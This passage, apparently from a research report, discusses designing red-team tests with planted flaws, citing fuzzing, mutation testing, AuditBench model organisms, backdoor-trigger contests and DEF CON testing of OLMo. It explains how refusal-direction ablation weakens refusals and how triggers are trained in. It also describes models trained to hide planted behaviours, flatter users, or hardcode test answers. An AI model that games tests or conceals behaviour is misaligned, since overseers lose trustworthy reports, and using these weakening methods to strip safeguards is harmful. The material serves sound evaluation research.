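A *fuzzer* looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. To compare fuzzers, researchers need programs with known bugs, but well-documented real bugs are scarce, so some tools inject artificial ones. One such tool, LAVA, runs a program on a sample input and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that crashes the program when those bytes have a particular value.

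Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected bugs, using 733,000 hours of processor time. In 16 of these programs, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 injected bugs. Three of the programs also contained a total of 50 previously reported real bugs, but no fuzzer found any of them.

The researchers' main explanation is where the bugs lie. They define a program's *main path* as the steps between pieces of code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from this path. LAVA tends to put bugs there because it inserts them only along the route its sample input takes. In `file`, a program that identifies file types, every injected bug was within one step, while the two real bugs the researchers traced by hand lay behind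 at least two functions off the path. A weakened target is an extreme case of the same problem, because every tester starts with the direct request, which is where its flaw lies.

But the score of zero exaggerates the difference. Most of the real bugs corrupt memory without reliably causing a crash, and the researchers ran the fuzzers without the usual detector for such errors. The 17 bugs they examined in `tcpdump`, a network tool, needed command-line options that were off, so no fuzzer could have reached them. People had already fuzzed `file` for years, so its easiest bugs had probably been fixed. In a later experiment, much improved versions of two of the fuzzers found three of the four known bugs in `file`, but only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour run.

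A fuzzer called QSYM found the most planted bugs in 10 of the 16 programs, but neither it nor any other fuzzer found a real bug. The experiment shows that the planted bugs were easier to find. Even if the scores of zero on real bugs are fair, they can't show whether fuzzers that are better at finding planted bugs are also better at finding real ones, which is what matters for a proficiency test.

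A score can depend heavily on how the organiser plants the flaws. Many of the bugs that LAVA injects are triggered only when four bytes hold one specific value out of about 4.3 billion. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 injected bugs without help. It found 655 when given a list of constants copied from each program's code, because the list included the values that trigger the bugs. Such a list should help much less with real bugs, which usually depend on calculations over several parts of the input.

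The people who injected the bugs had tried to make some of them harder with conditions such as

*xy* − *z* = *C*,

where *x*, *y* and *z* come from the input and *C* is a constant. Several fuzzers simplified the problem by setting two of the three values to 0 or 1. With *x* and *y* both 0, for example, only −*z* = *C* remains, which is no harder than the original kind of bug.

Bundt and colleagues still recommend injecting bugs, because it takes little effort and testers know which bugs they planted. They want injection tools to place bugs further from commonly executed code and to give the bugs conditions without such shortcuts.

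### Small code changes as substitutes for real faults

The evidence from ordinary software tests is more encouraging. Developers rerun a *test suite*, a collection of checks, whenever they change a program. To measure how good a suite is, researchers make thousands of *mutants*, copies of the program with one small change each, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. The suite's *mutation score* is the share of mutants it detects.

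Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults in five Java programs. They started from 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and kept those whose fault they could reproduce and separate from unrelated edits. They then built 480 pairs of test suites. The suites in each pair differed by one test, and only one suite caught the real fault.

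For 73% of the real faults, these pairs show that a test exposing the fault also catches mutants that the old suite missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% did not correspond to mutants.

A new test might catch more mutants just because it runs more of the program. But in 258 of the 480 pairs, the extra test did not increase code coverage (the share of code that the suite ran), so the researchers could examine mutant detection separately from coverage. Across 35,141 automatically generated suites, those that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, regardless of coverage. This relationship was stronger than the one between coverage and real faults.

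However, Just and colleagues did not control for the number of tests in a suite. Suppose that every test has a 2% chance of catching any given fault, real or artificial. A suite of *n* independent tests then catches

1 − 0.98^*n*

of both kinds, which is 18% for 10 tests and 87% for 100. Mutation scores would predict real fault detection very well, although no test was better than any other.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found that the correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection became weak in both C and Java programs when they held the number of tests constant. They also found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. But suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.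 Very high scores were therefore informative, although differences between ordinary scores meant little.

A red team's size matters to someone hiring it, even if it is also a nuisance in interpreting the team's score, because a team that makes more attempts will probably find more planted flaws and more natural ones. The score is useful if the team will make as many attempts on the buyer's system as it made on the test, but misleading if it will make fewer.

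Planted flaws can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) reports that mutants resembled real faults, but that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. According to Papadakis and colleagues, that study covered 38 real faults in one program of about 5,000 lines, so the result may not generalize. It is still evidence against assuming that artificial flaws are always easier to detect than real ones.

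The fuzzing and mutation studies probably disagree partly because their flaws are placed differently. Mutants are spread systematically through a program, while LAVA's bugs follow one route. The real faults also differ. Just and colleagues used faults that developers had found and fixed during normal work, while many of the real bugs in the fuzzing study were in heavily tested software. Neither study includes undiscovered faults, which are the ones a buyer most wants to know about.

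### Behaviours hidden in language models

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known undesirable behaviour so that they can study ways of finding it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

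The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour or on synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations that had found it. Many of these models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used either supervised fine-tuning on answers that did not reveal the behaviour or a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that do. This produced four models per behaviour, one for each combination of planting method and training against disclosure.

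The auditor was an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had for that run, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target then continues outside the chat format. The success rate on models trained on documents was 86.6% or 82.6%, depending on how they were trained against disclosure, so the overall average implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Continuing a text is much like training on documents, so the tool's score depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour, as AFL's score did with the list of constants.

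Tools that read or change a model's activations helped on some targets and hurt on others. The table shows how the average success rate with five such tools differed from the rate with chat alone.

| Planting method | Training against disclosure | Difference from chat alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 |
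| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

Someone who tested only on the models in the first row would conclude that access to activations helps an auditor, while testing only on those in the last row would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all kinds of tools, nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone on the models in the last row, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

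The way the researchers developed the tools may exaggerate this reversal. They tuned the tools on 12 of the models, all from the two groups given supervised fine-tuning against disclosure, and then included those models in the results. This gave the tools an advantage on the easier targets.

The choice of planted behaviour can also change which auditor looks better, so a test with only one behaviour could favour either method. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program that puts models through many scenarios. For models that defer to mistaken users, the agent identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with these summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it identified the behaviour in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone.

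Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. The agent did not use a simpler text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri. In another case, a tool detected activity related to programming competitions in a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The agent then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A red team's tools may similarly be a poor predictor of what the team will find.

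The scoring has a weakness that would affect any test with planted flaws. The researchers did not remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent could report a genuine problem and get no credit because it was not the planted one.

### Traces of the planting

An auditor can also find a planted behaviour by detecting signs of the training that created it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such signs in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and computed the average difference in activations,

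*δ* = average of (*h*₁ − *h*₀),

where *h*₁ comes from the fine-tuned model and *h*₀ from the original at the same position in the same text. Averaging removes changes that vary from text to text and keeps the constant ones. If the differences on two texts are (4, 1) and (4, −1), for example, the average is (4, 0).

The researchers could learn a lot about the fine-tuning from the average difference. When they added it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cakes instead. An agent based on GPT-5 that had this kind of evidence and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the evidence could ask 50 questions but identified the subject for 39%.

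Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, so a flaw that arises naturally during it may be much harder to find this way. Minder and colleagues suspect that narrow fine-tuning overfits because every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time.

Ablation leaves an even simpler trace. By the earlier formula, it changes a weight matrix *W* by −*rr*ᵀ*W*, a matrix whose columns are all multiples of the refusal direction *r*. An auditor with the weights of both models could subtract one from the other and find *r* without sending any prompts. That would show how the organiser made the target, but it would not test whether the auditor could find a jailbreak. A red team that can only chat with the target cannot see such traces.

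Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of unrelated and original text, the agent mostly failed to identify the subject, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried the same remedy while keeping the planted behaviour about as frequent as it was without mixing. In eight comparisons on one family of models, mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to detect in two, easier in two and about as hard in four. The two studies used different tests, but part of the effect Minder and colleagues found may have come from planting the false facts less firmly.

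Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods to plant one of three harmless quirks in each model, such as recommending Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read activations still detected the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and the training method that made detection easiest for one quirk, tool or base model was often not the one that made it easiest for another.

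The researchers checked one quirk and found that changing the order of the training data made little difference. The variation between training methods is therefore unlikely to be just noise between runs.

The largest difference came from planting a quirk indirectly, by training new models on the outputs of existing model organisms. This made the quirk much harder to detect. One tool identified it 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained on the quirk directly. An organiser could therefore make a planted behaviour look easy or hard to find without changing how often it appears.

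These results come from tests on small models with harmless quirks, using tools that had access to activations. The researchers also excluded models whose quirks were too easy to guess from ordinary outputs. The results are strong evidence against judging an interpretability tool on a single model with a planted quirk, but they provide little evidence about which red team would do best through a chat window.

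### Checking a planted model for side effects

Part of the variation may come from damage to the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for deciding whether a model organism is realistic enough to test auditors on:

- **Behaviour:** the model shows the planted behaviour when its trigger is present and not when the trigger is absent.
- **Capabilities:** the model keeps the original's knowledge and its quality in ordinary conversation.
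- **Naturalness:** its written reasoning looks like the original's, and its activations don't give away the purpose of the training.

Under the first criterion, the rate of the behaviour should be high with the trigger (*r*) and low without it (*r*ᶜ). If an organiser imitated a jailbreak weakness by removing a model's refusals, both rates would be close to 1, because the model would answer the forbidden request with or without the jailbreak.

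Wang and colleagues applied their criteria to 80 existing model organisms that follow hidden rules in yes-or-no decisions. The organisms' conversation quality was 85.7% of the original model's, but their score for natural reasoning was only 46.7%. Retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of the damage.

Damage to a model can make a planted behaviour harder to find. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, a tool that translates activations into words detected the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This pattern did not hold throughout the 163 models that Wang and colleagues trained to have biases in medical reasoning. A similar tool revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (0.49), but less about gender bias in models with better conversation quality (−0.40).

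The researchers say that validation scores predict how easily an auditor can find a planted behaviour. In their data, the direction of that relationship depends on the behaviour and the measure, and they acknowledge having shown only correlations. The validation criteria look more useful for rejecting badly damaged models than for estimating how hard a test will be.

Wang and colleagues also recommend moving a trained model's weights partway back towards the original's:

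*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁,

where *W*₀ is the original model, *W*₁ the trained one and *q* the share of the training that remains. In one model with an age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before. At 0.6 and below, it became too rare to meet the researchers' standard for a planted behaviour. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as *q* fell.

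They advise against mixing in ordinary conversations by default, a remedy like the one Minder and colleagues suggest. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the models' reasoning less natural. In one mixture, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% in the original model. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the medical models had almost no activation traces for mixing to remove.

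### From hidden behaviours to jailbreaks

A red team looking for a jailbreak knows which answers the developer's policy forbids and has to find an input that produces one. AuditBench's agent often had the opposite task. A model that flatters everyone does so in reply to ordinary messages, so the agent only had to notice the flattery and describe it. Success at this is better evidence of skill at judging and reporting than of skill at searching for jailbreaks.

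One AuditBench behaviour is closer to a jailbreak weakness because it depends on a narrow trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. With a tool that makes the model write the user's side of many conversations, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the trigger.

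This probably worked because such users appeared in the training that planted the behaviour. Natural jailbreak weaknesses don't come from such training, so the same tool could do very well on a planted trigger and contribute nothing on a natural weakness.

Software bugs are more like jailbreak weaknesses in this respect, because a crash is easy to recognise but the input that causes it is hard to find. But many fuzzers can measure which parts of a program each input reaches and build on the inputs that get further. A red team learns much less from a refusal about how close an attempt came to succeeding.

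Some natural weaknesses are also less well hidden than the real bugs in the fuzzing study. Timm and colleagues' random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison with heavily fuzzed software fits the last two better.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective planted in a model. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent that starts fresh on every run. The exercise distinguished the three successful teams from the fourth, but a single planted objective can't show whether those three would also find flaws that arise more naturally.

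## Planting narrow weaknesses

If a weakened target is too easy, the organiser can choose from five kinds of target between a model without refusals and an unmodified model whose weaknesses are unknown. The organiser creates the weakness in three of them, and the other two use weaknesses that arose naturally.

| Design | Natural failure it resembles | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Partial ablation | Refusals that are weak in general | Measurements after the edit |
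| Flaw tied to a trigger | A suffix that works with any request | The trigger that the organiser chose |
| Gap in safety training | Mismatched generalization | The list of what the organiser left out |
| Older or weaker model | Its weaknesses are natural | Published findings |
| Current model | Its weakness is natural | The developer's unpublished findings |

### Partial ablation

Full ablation subtracts the whole component of the activations *h* along the refusal direction *r*. Partial ablation subtracts only a share *λ* of it, between 0 and 1:

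*h*′ = *h* − *λr*(*r* · *h*).

In the earlier example, the average component was 7 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones, and the model refused above 4. With *λ* = 0.25, the harmful average falls to 5.25, so the model still refuses a typical harmful request. A milder request's component falls from 5 to 3.75, so the model answers it. With *λ* = 0.5, the harmful average falls to 3.5, and the model answers most direct requests.

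At a low setting, the edit can make jailbreaks easier while the model still refuses direct requests. It slightly weakens the model's tendency to refuse, so an attack that failed on the original model may now work.

Partial ablation therefore controls a target's difficulty without planting any particular flaw. The organiser has to measure which prompts work after the edit, and teams will find others that the organiser never tried. Nearly every kind of attack also works on the target, so it can't show whether a team would find a weakness that only one kind of attack exploits.

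Some evidence suggests that refusal can be adjusted by degrees. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) shifted the activations of eight models along each model's refusal direction. Half the shift always had a smaller effect than the full shift. The same relative shift undid 41% of the refusals that added text had caused in a Llama model, but 92% in two other models, so an organiser has to calibrate each model separately. The experiment added or subtracted fixed amounts, which is similar but not identical to scaling the component along the refusal direction.

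The choice of direction matters too. Joad and colleagues found that added refusal directions for safety topics reached their full effect at lower strengths than those for incomplete questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities.

A weaker edit can also increase refusals. In one experiment in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing the refusal direction from the output of a single layer raised an OLMo model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. This edit was partial because it covered only one layer, not because it used a small *λ*, but the result is a good reason to measure a target's refusal rate instead of assuming that it falls in proportion to the strength of the edit.

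Ablation also moves activations towards zero, which may be far from their usual values. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) found that full ablation made one model with an unusual recurrent design write nonsense. They restored coherent answers by setting the ablated component to its average for harmless requests instead of zero. Their method has its own scale, on which 0 gives every prompt the harmless average and 1 gives every prompt the harmful average.

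An intermediate value on that scale would make a poor test target. Halfway along, every prompt in the example would have a component of 4.5, and the model would refuse requests for poems as well as requests for weapons. An organiser could instead shrink each prompt's distance from the harmless average, *ν*:

*h*′ = *h* − *λr*(*r* · *h* − *r* · *ν*).

With *λ* = 0.5, the harmful average falls from 7 to 4.5 while the harmless average stays at 2, so the model can still tell the two apart.

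To choose among such settings, *Refusal Steering* (2025) fixes how much refusal to remove, then picks the setting that reaches this level with the least change to answers that were not refusals. This rule is useful, but a test organiser would also need an upper limit, because removing too much refusal brings back the original problem.

### A flaw tied to a trigger

An organiser can also train a model to refuse forbidden requests unless they contain a secret string, called a *trigger*. Such a model resembles one with a natural weakness to a single machine-optimised suffix. In a contest described in *Competition Report* (2024), Rando, Croce and colleagues trained five copies of Llama-2 7B, each with a different trigger, and asked teams to find strings that made the models' answers as harmful as possible.

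The rules limited each string to between 5 and 15 tokens and banned strings that contained instructions of their own. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English. A separate model scored each answer for safety, giving more harmful answers lower scores. The total score across the five models was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones. Twelve teams entered, and the best two reached −33.4 and −29.7. One entrant recovered one of the triggers exactly.

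The winning methods would be of little use against an ordinary chat model because they relied on comparing five sibling models. The top two teams had the weights of all five and looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between them, since training on a trigger changes the representations of its tokens. The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² five-token strings. For four of the models, the winners cut the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates, which leaves fewer than a billion strings. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor will rarely have such a set of models.

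An answer key with one trigger per model also proved incomplete. On one model, the winners' string had a stronger effect than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. The string counted as a success only because the contest scored effects rather than similarity to the planted trigger.

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 planted 1,000 triggers in a model, each of which made it produce a particular text. Teams had to find the triggers from the texts, and were scored both on whether their strings produced the texts and on how closely the strings resembled the planted triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that finding strings that worked was much easier than finding the planted ones. The best methods scored about 0.16 out of 1 for resemblance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*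 (2026) gives the best score as about 0.17 and the score for random guessing as 0.14.

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification step to separate planted triggers from other strings that behave like them. This step retests each candidate with reworded prompts and small changes. An organiser needs a step like this to score a team's findings, but should still record unplanted strings that work, because a buyer would want to know about them.

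The choice of trigger affects what the test measures, because a random string is nearly impossible to find by chatting, while a common phrase may turn up by luck. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), random words make precise triggers but are easy for people to notice, while common phrases escape notice but also set off the behaviour in ordinary use. Fine-tuning can also make a model susceptible to a particular style of prompt, which would be fairer to a team that has to reason its way to the flaw.

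### Gaps in safety training

A third option is to leave something out of the safety training, such as a language or text format. The model then refuses a forbidden request in plain English but may answer it in the omitted language. This reproduces the cause of mismatched generalization as well as its symptom, which makes it the most realistic of the three artificial designs. This option requires a model that has not yet had safety training, so it suits developers better than outside organisers.

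Leaving a topic out of the safety data works less well. If the data contains nothing about fraud, the model may answer direct requests about fraud, so the team doesn't need a jailbreak. Such a target tests whether a team asks about every part of the policy, but a weakened target already tests that.

The answer key lists the gaps the organiser left in the refusal training, but the model may refuse there anyway. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that languages with good safety training share one refusal direction. If a language left out of the training shares it too, the model may refuse in that language without having seen any examples in it. However, *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) finds that safety training in languages with plenty of data does not carry over reliably to languages with less, unless the training includes examples in those languages.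 A gap is therefore more likely to last in a less common language. The model may also write that language badly, so its answers would give little real help and few judges could check them.

Leaving data out may also change how the model behaves elsewhere, so an organiser can't assume that only the intended gap has opened.

### Keeping a trained-in flaw narrow

Any kind of training can make a planted flaw broader than intended. In one case, harmful fine-tuning on one category of request weakened refusals in most others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a further kind of spread, where training on a narrow task causes not just fewer refusals but other bad behaviour far outside that task. Why this happens remains an open question.

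*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect less robust than earlier work suggested, since small properties of the training data could change it. A few good examples seemed to cure the misbehaviour almost at once, but most of the improvement came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers removed that difference, the models could again switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour. This fragility is little help to an organiser, because a flaw that depends on something as incidental as answer length is hard to confine by design.

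The trigger contest also shows that targets made the same way can differ. Without any added string, the first two models had average safety scores of 2.78 and 2.56. Random strings lowered the first model's score to −0.50, but the second's only to 2.38. So the first model was vulnerable to added text in general, and a team could lower that model's score without finding anything close to the trigger.

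Including examples of refusal in the training data can limit how far a planted weakness spreads, as Qi and colleagues showed with a model that had a secret trigger. An organiser can measure the remaining spread with the method from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which compares each model's change from its original with the change after similar but harmless training. If both kinds of training weaken refusals outside the flaw by the same amount, the cause is fine-tuning in general, not the planted behaviour.

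### Older models and past flaws

An organiser can avoid training altogether by using an older or weaker model whose weaknesses are already in the literature. The weaknesses are real and the organiser gets an answer key without extra work, but the teams may have read the same papers. A team that uses a published attack template shows that it keeps up with the field, which has some value to a buyer but is little evidence that it can find anything new.

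Old models may also be too easy to attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated red teamer succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against the newest one.

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a software security test from 72 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects for building AI agents. The benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, runs the old, vulnerable version of each project and hides the description of the flaw from the auditor. A separate program checks whether an attack caused the harm, so the auditor can't declare its own success.

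The benchmark scores discovery and exploitation separately as well as together. These are the results for the researchers' own AI auditor, averaged over three runs:

| What the auditor receives | What it has to do | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Find the flaw | 71.8 |
| Description of the flaw and running system | Exploit it | 88.0 |
| Source code and running system | Find and exploit it | 59.3 |

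If finding and exploiting a flaw were independent, the auditor would do both 0.718 × 0.880 = 63% of the time, close to the 59% observed. In the first run, 20 of the 29 failures happened because the auditor never found the flaw. An organiser could divide a red-team test in the same way. Some teams would have to find the weakness, and others would be told about it and asked to obtain real harmful help. A team that failed only at finding the weakness would need to improve its search.

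Because the flaws were public, the AI model behind the auditor might have learned about them in training. Liang and colleagues tested this on 20 of the tasks by renaming parts of the code, deleting comments and moving files. The discovery rate fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, so the auditor did not depend much on familiar names, though it may still have used what it had learned in training about how particular flaws worked. An organiser can't disguise a documented jailbreak so easily, because the published prompt will work on the old model however the test is presented.

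The auditor also found eight real vulnerabilities that were not on the answer key and received no credit for them. In a check of one project, two of the five flaws the auditor reported were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was real but outside it, and two were false alarms. Scoring by the answer key alone would count the real flaw outside the scope the same as a false alarm.

### OLMo at DEF CON

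At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had not planted a flaw in the model, so they had no list of known flaws to check reports against. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The organisers wanted evidence that OLMo failed to meet the claims in its *model card*, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the model card. Most early submissions were single jailbreaks, which could not show that the model failed more often than its documentation implied. The panel therefore began awarding $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. By the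 end of the first day, it had received so many jailbreaks that it stopped paying $50 for them.

The winner of the prize for best single submission described the submission in an article for CSET. An early attempt had got past the safeguards by switching between languages, but the judges struggled to grade submissions that weren't in English, so the organisers began to require English. The winning report, on legal advice, showed that OLMo would confidently summarise laws that did not exist. The judges asked for 20 different prompts as evidence. The model card had not excluded legal advice, so the organisers added a warning.

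This exercise tested how well participants chose what to ask, gathered evidence and reported their findings. The organisers rewarded a finding that no planted jailbreak would have covered. One participant began with single jailbreaks, learned from the panel's feedback and eventually earned $2,350. The organisers logged every prompt and output, so nobody could report only the attempts that had worked. But nobody knew how many flaws OLMo had, so the results can't show what share the participants found.

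The organisers also did not fully understand their own target. OLMo ran with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful content. While reading the reports, the organisers discovered that when WildGuard detected a problem, the system did not insert a refusal itself but only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier than they had expected. If the teams had been scored against an answer key, the same mistake would have inflated their scores.

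### An undisclosed weakness in a current model

The most realistic red-teaming test with a known answer would use a current model in which the developer has found a natural weakness and told nobody. Teams would attack the model as usual, and the developer would check whether they found it. *OpenAnt* (2026) argues similarly for testing software auditors on real programs, where they can't succeed by recognising patterns in artificial examples. Because that test looks for previously unknown flaws, it can't show how many an auditor missed. A developer who knows of a weakness beforehand can at least tell whether a team missed that one.

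This design has drawbacks that the others do not. The developer must leave the weakness open until the test ends, preferably on a private copy of the model, and can use it only once if a team might disclose it. Because the developer's own testers found the weakness, the test may favour teams that work as they do. A single weakness also gives a score of either zero or one, which is weak evidence of a team's chance of finding the next one.

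No published test of this kind on jailbreaks seems to exist, but David and Gervais (2026) ran a similar test on software bugs in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They used six already public bugs linked to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and gave three other AI models only the affected source files, without the answer key. Each model tried each bug three times. GPT-5.5 found the right bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in one and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives dates from May 2025, so the model may have been an older and weaker one.

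The models often reported a different, plausible problem in the same file. Once, GPT-5.5 found a real bug from the list when its task was to find another. David and Gervais counted this separately from the correct answers. The same rule would suit a jailbreak test, where a good team may find a working attack that the developer missed.

### Checks before the test

Before using an artificial target, an organiser should compare it with the model it came from. Most importantly, the target should refuse direct requests as often as the original does. If it refuses 300 varied direct requests in a row, it probably answers fewer than 1% of such requests, since a model that answered 1% would answer at least one of the 300 about 95% of the time.

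The target's abilities should also be unchanged, both in ordinary use and when a red team exploits the flaw. Otherwise, a team might break the model and get only nonsensical answers.

Outside the planted flaw, the model's vulnerability profile should be close to the original's. Chang and colleagues found a corrected correlation of about 0.98 when they changed only the post-training seed, so a similar correlation here would mean that planting the flaw changed the profile no more than repeating the post-training does. A correlation of 0.81 would mean that it changed the profile about as much as a new pretraining run.

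A high correlation is not enough, because changes that affect every prompt equally don't lower it. If three prompts worked 10%, 20% and 30% of the time before the edit and 30%, 40% and 50% afterwards, the correlation is a perfect 1, though the model has become much easier to jailbreak. The organiser should compare the average rates too. Partial ablation will usually fail this comparison because it is meant to raise the average rate, so it is better suited to testing a red team's general persistence than its ability to find a particular flaw.

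Lastly, the planting should leave no obvious trace. For a team that can only chat with the model, this mainly means that the model doesn't reveal the flaw when asked. If the team has the weights, the organiser should avoid also providing sibling models with different flaws, since access to such models gave the trigger contest's leaders their advantage. When the original model is public, a determined team can compare it with the altered one, so the organiser may have to withhold the weights.

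### Ranking the same teams twice

A target can pass all these checks and still reward the wrong skills. To find out, researchers could have the same red teams attack planted and natural weaknesses, rank the teams on each, and see whether the two rankings agree. For *n* teams without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a team's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose that six teams rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 on planted weaknesses and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 on natural ones. The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

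The trigger contest is half of this experiment. It scored the same teams on five planted models. For the 11 teams with complete results, the correlation between the rankings on any two models ranges from 0.64 to 0.90, averaging 0.79, so performance on one planted trigger predicted performance on another quite well. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between teams that made progress on most models and teams that made almost none. Among the top seven teams, the average falls to 0.53. Rando and colleagues did not test the teams on natural weaknesses, so even perfect agreement between the five rankings would not show that the contest identified good red teams.

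To measure how well teams find natural weaknesses, every team would also attack the same unmodified current models. Nobody has a complete list of these weaknesses, but teams can be ranked without one. Judges who don't know which team wrote which report could confirm the findings, merge variants of the same jailbreak, and add any weaknesses the developer already knew of. Each team's score would be the share of this combined list that it found.

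Several other choices affect whether the result means anything:

- Every team gets the same number of attempts, because extra attempts would raise both scores and create agreement without any difference in skill.
- Half the teams start with the planted targets and half with the natural ones, so that practice doesn't favour either.
- The organiser seals the answer key in advance and decides how to score findings that are not on it.
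- The planted flaws vary in difficulty, so that the teams don't all succeed or all fail.

The last of these takes some trial and error. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test, with a sealed answer key, in which an AI auditor looked for flaws planted in models that predict patient outcomes. Eight of the flaws reversed the effect of one risk factor. The auditor found seven of them in all three runs, including one that changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by a large amount. The eighth, which it missed every time, affected 18% of patients and had the smallest average effect. A narrow flaw is not necessarily hard to find, so the organiser should first try the targets on a few teams that won't take part in the experiment.

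The experiment would need many teams. With 12 teams and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.88, too wide to distinguish a useless test from an excellent one. With 30 teams, it narrows to about 0.30 to 0.79. Using too few weaknesses per team would also hide a real relationship by making the scores less reliable. If the true correlation is 0.8 and each set of scores has a reliability of 0.6, the expected observed correlation is about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

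Hiring thirty commercial red teams would be expensive, so a first version could use automated red teamers with different models, tools and search methods. These can start fresh on every target and never pass on the answer. A strong correlation among them would justify repeating the experiment with a smaller number of human teams, who may rely on different skills. Researchers could also compare the five designs and include a fully ablated model as a target, where the ranking should be uninformative because nearly every team should succeed.
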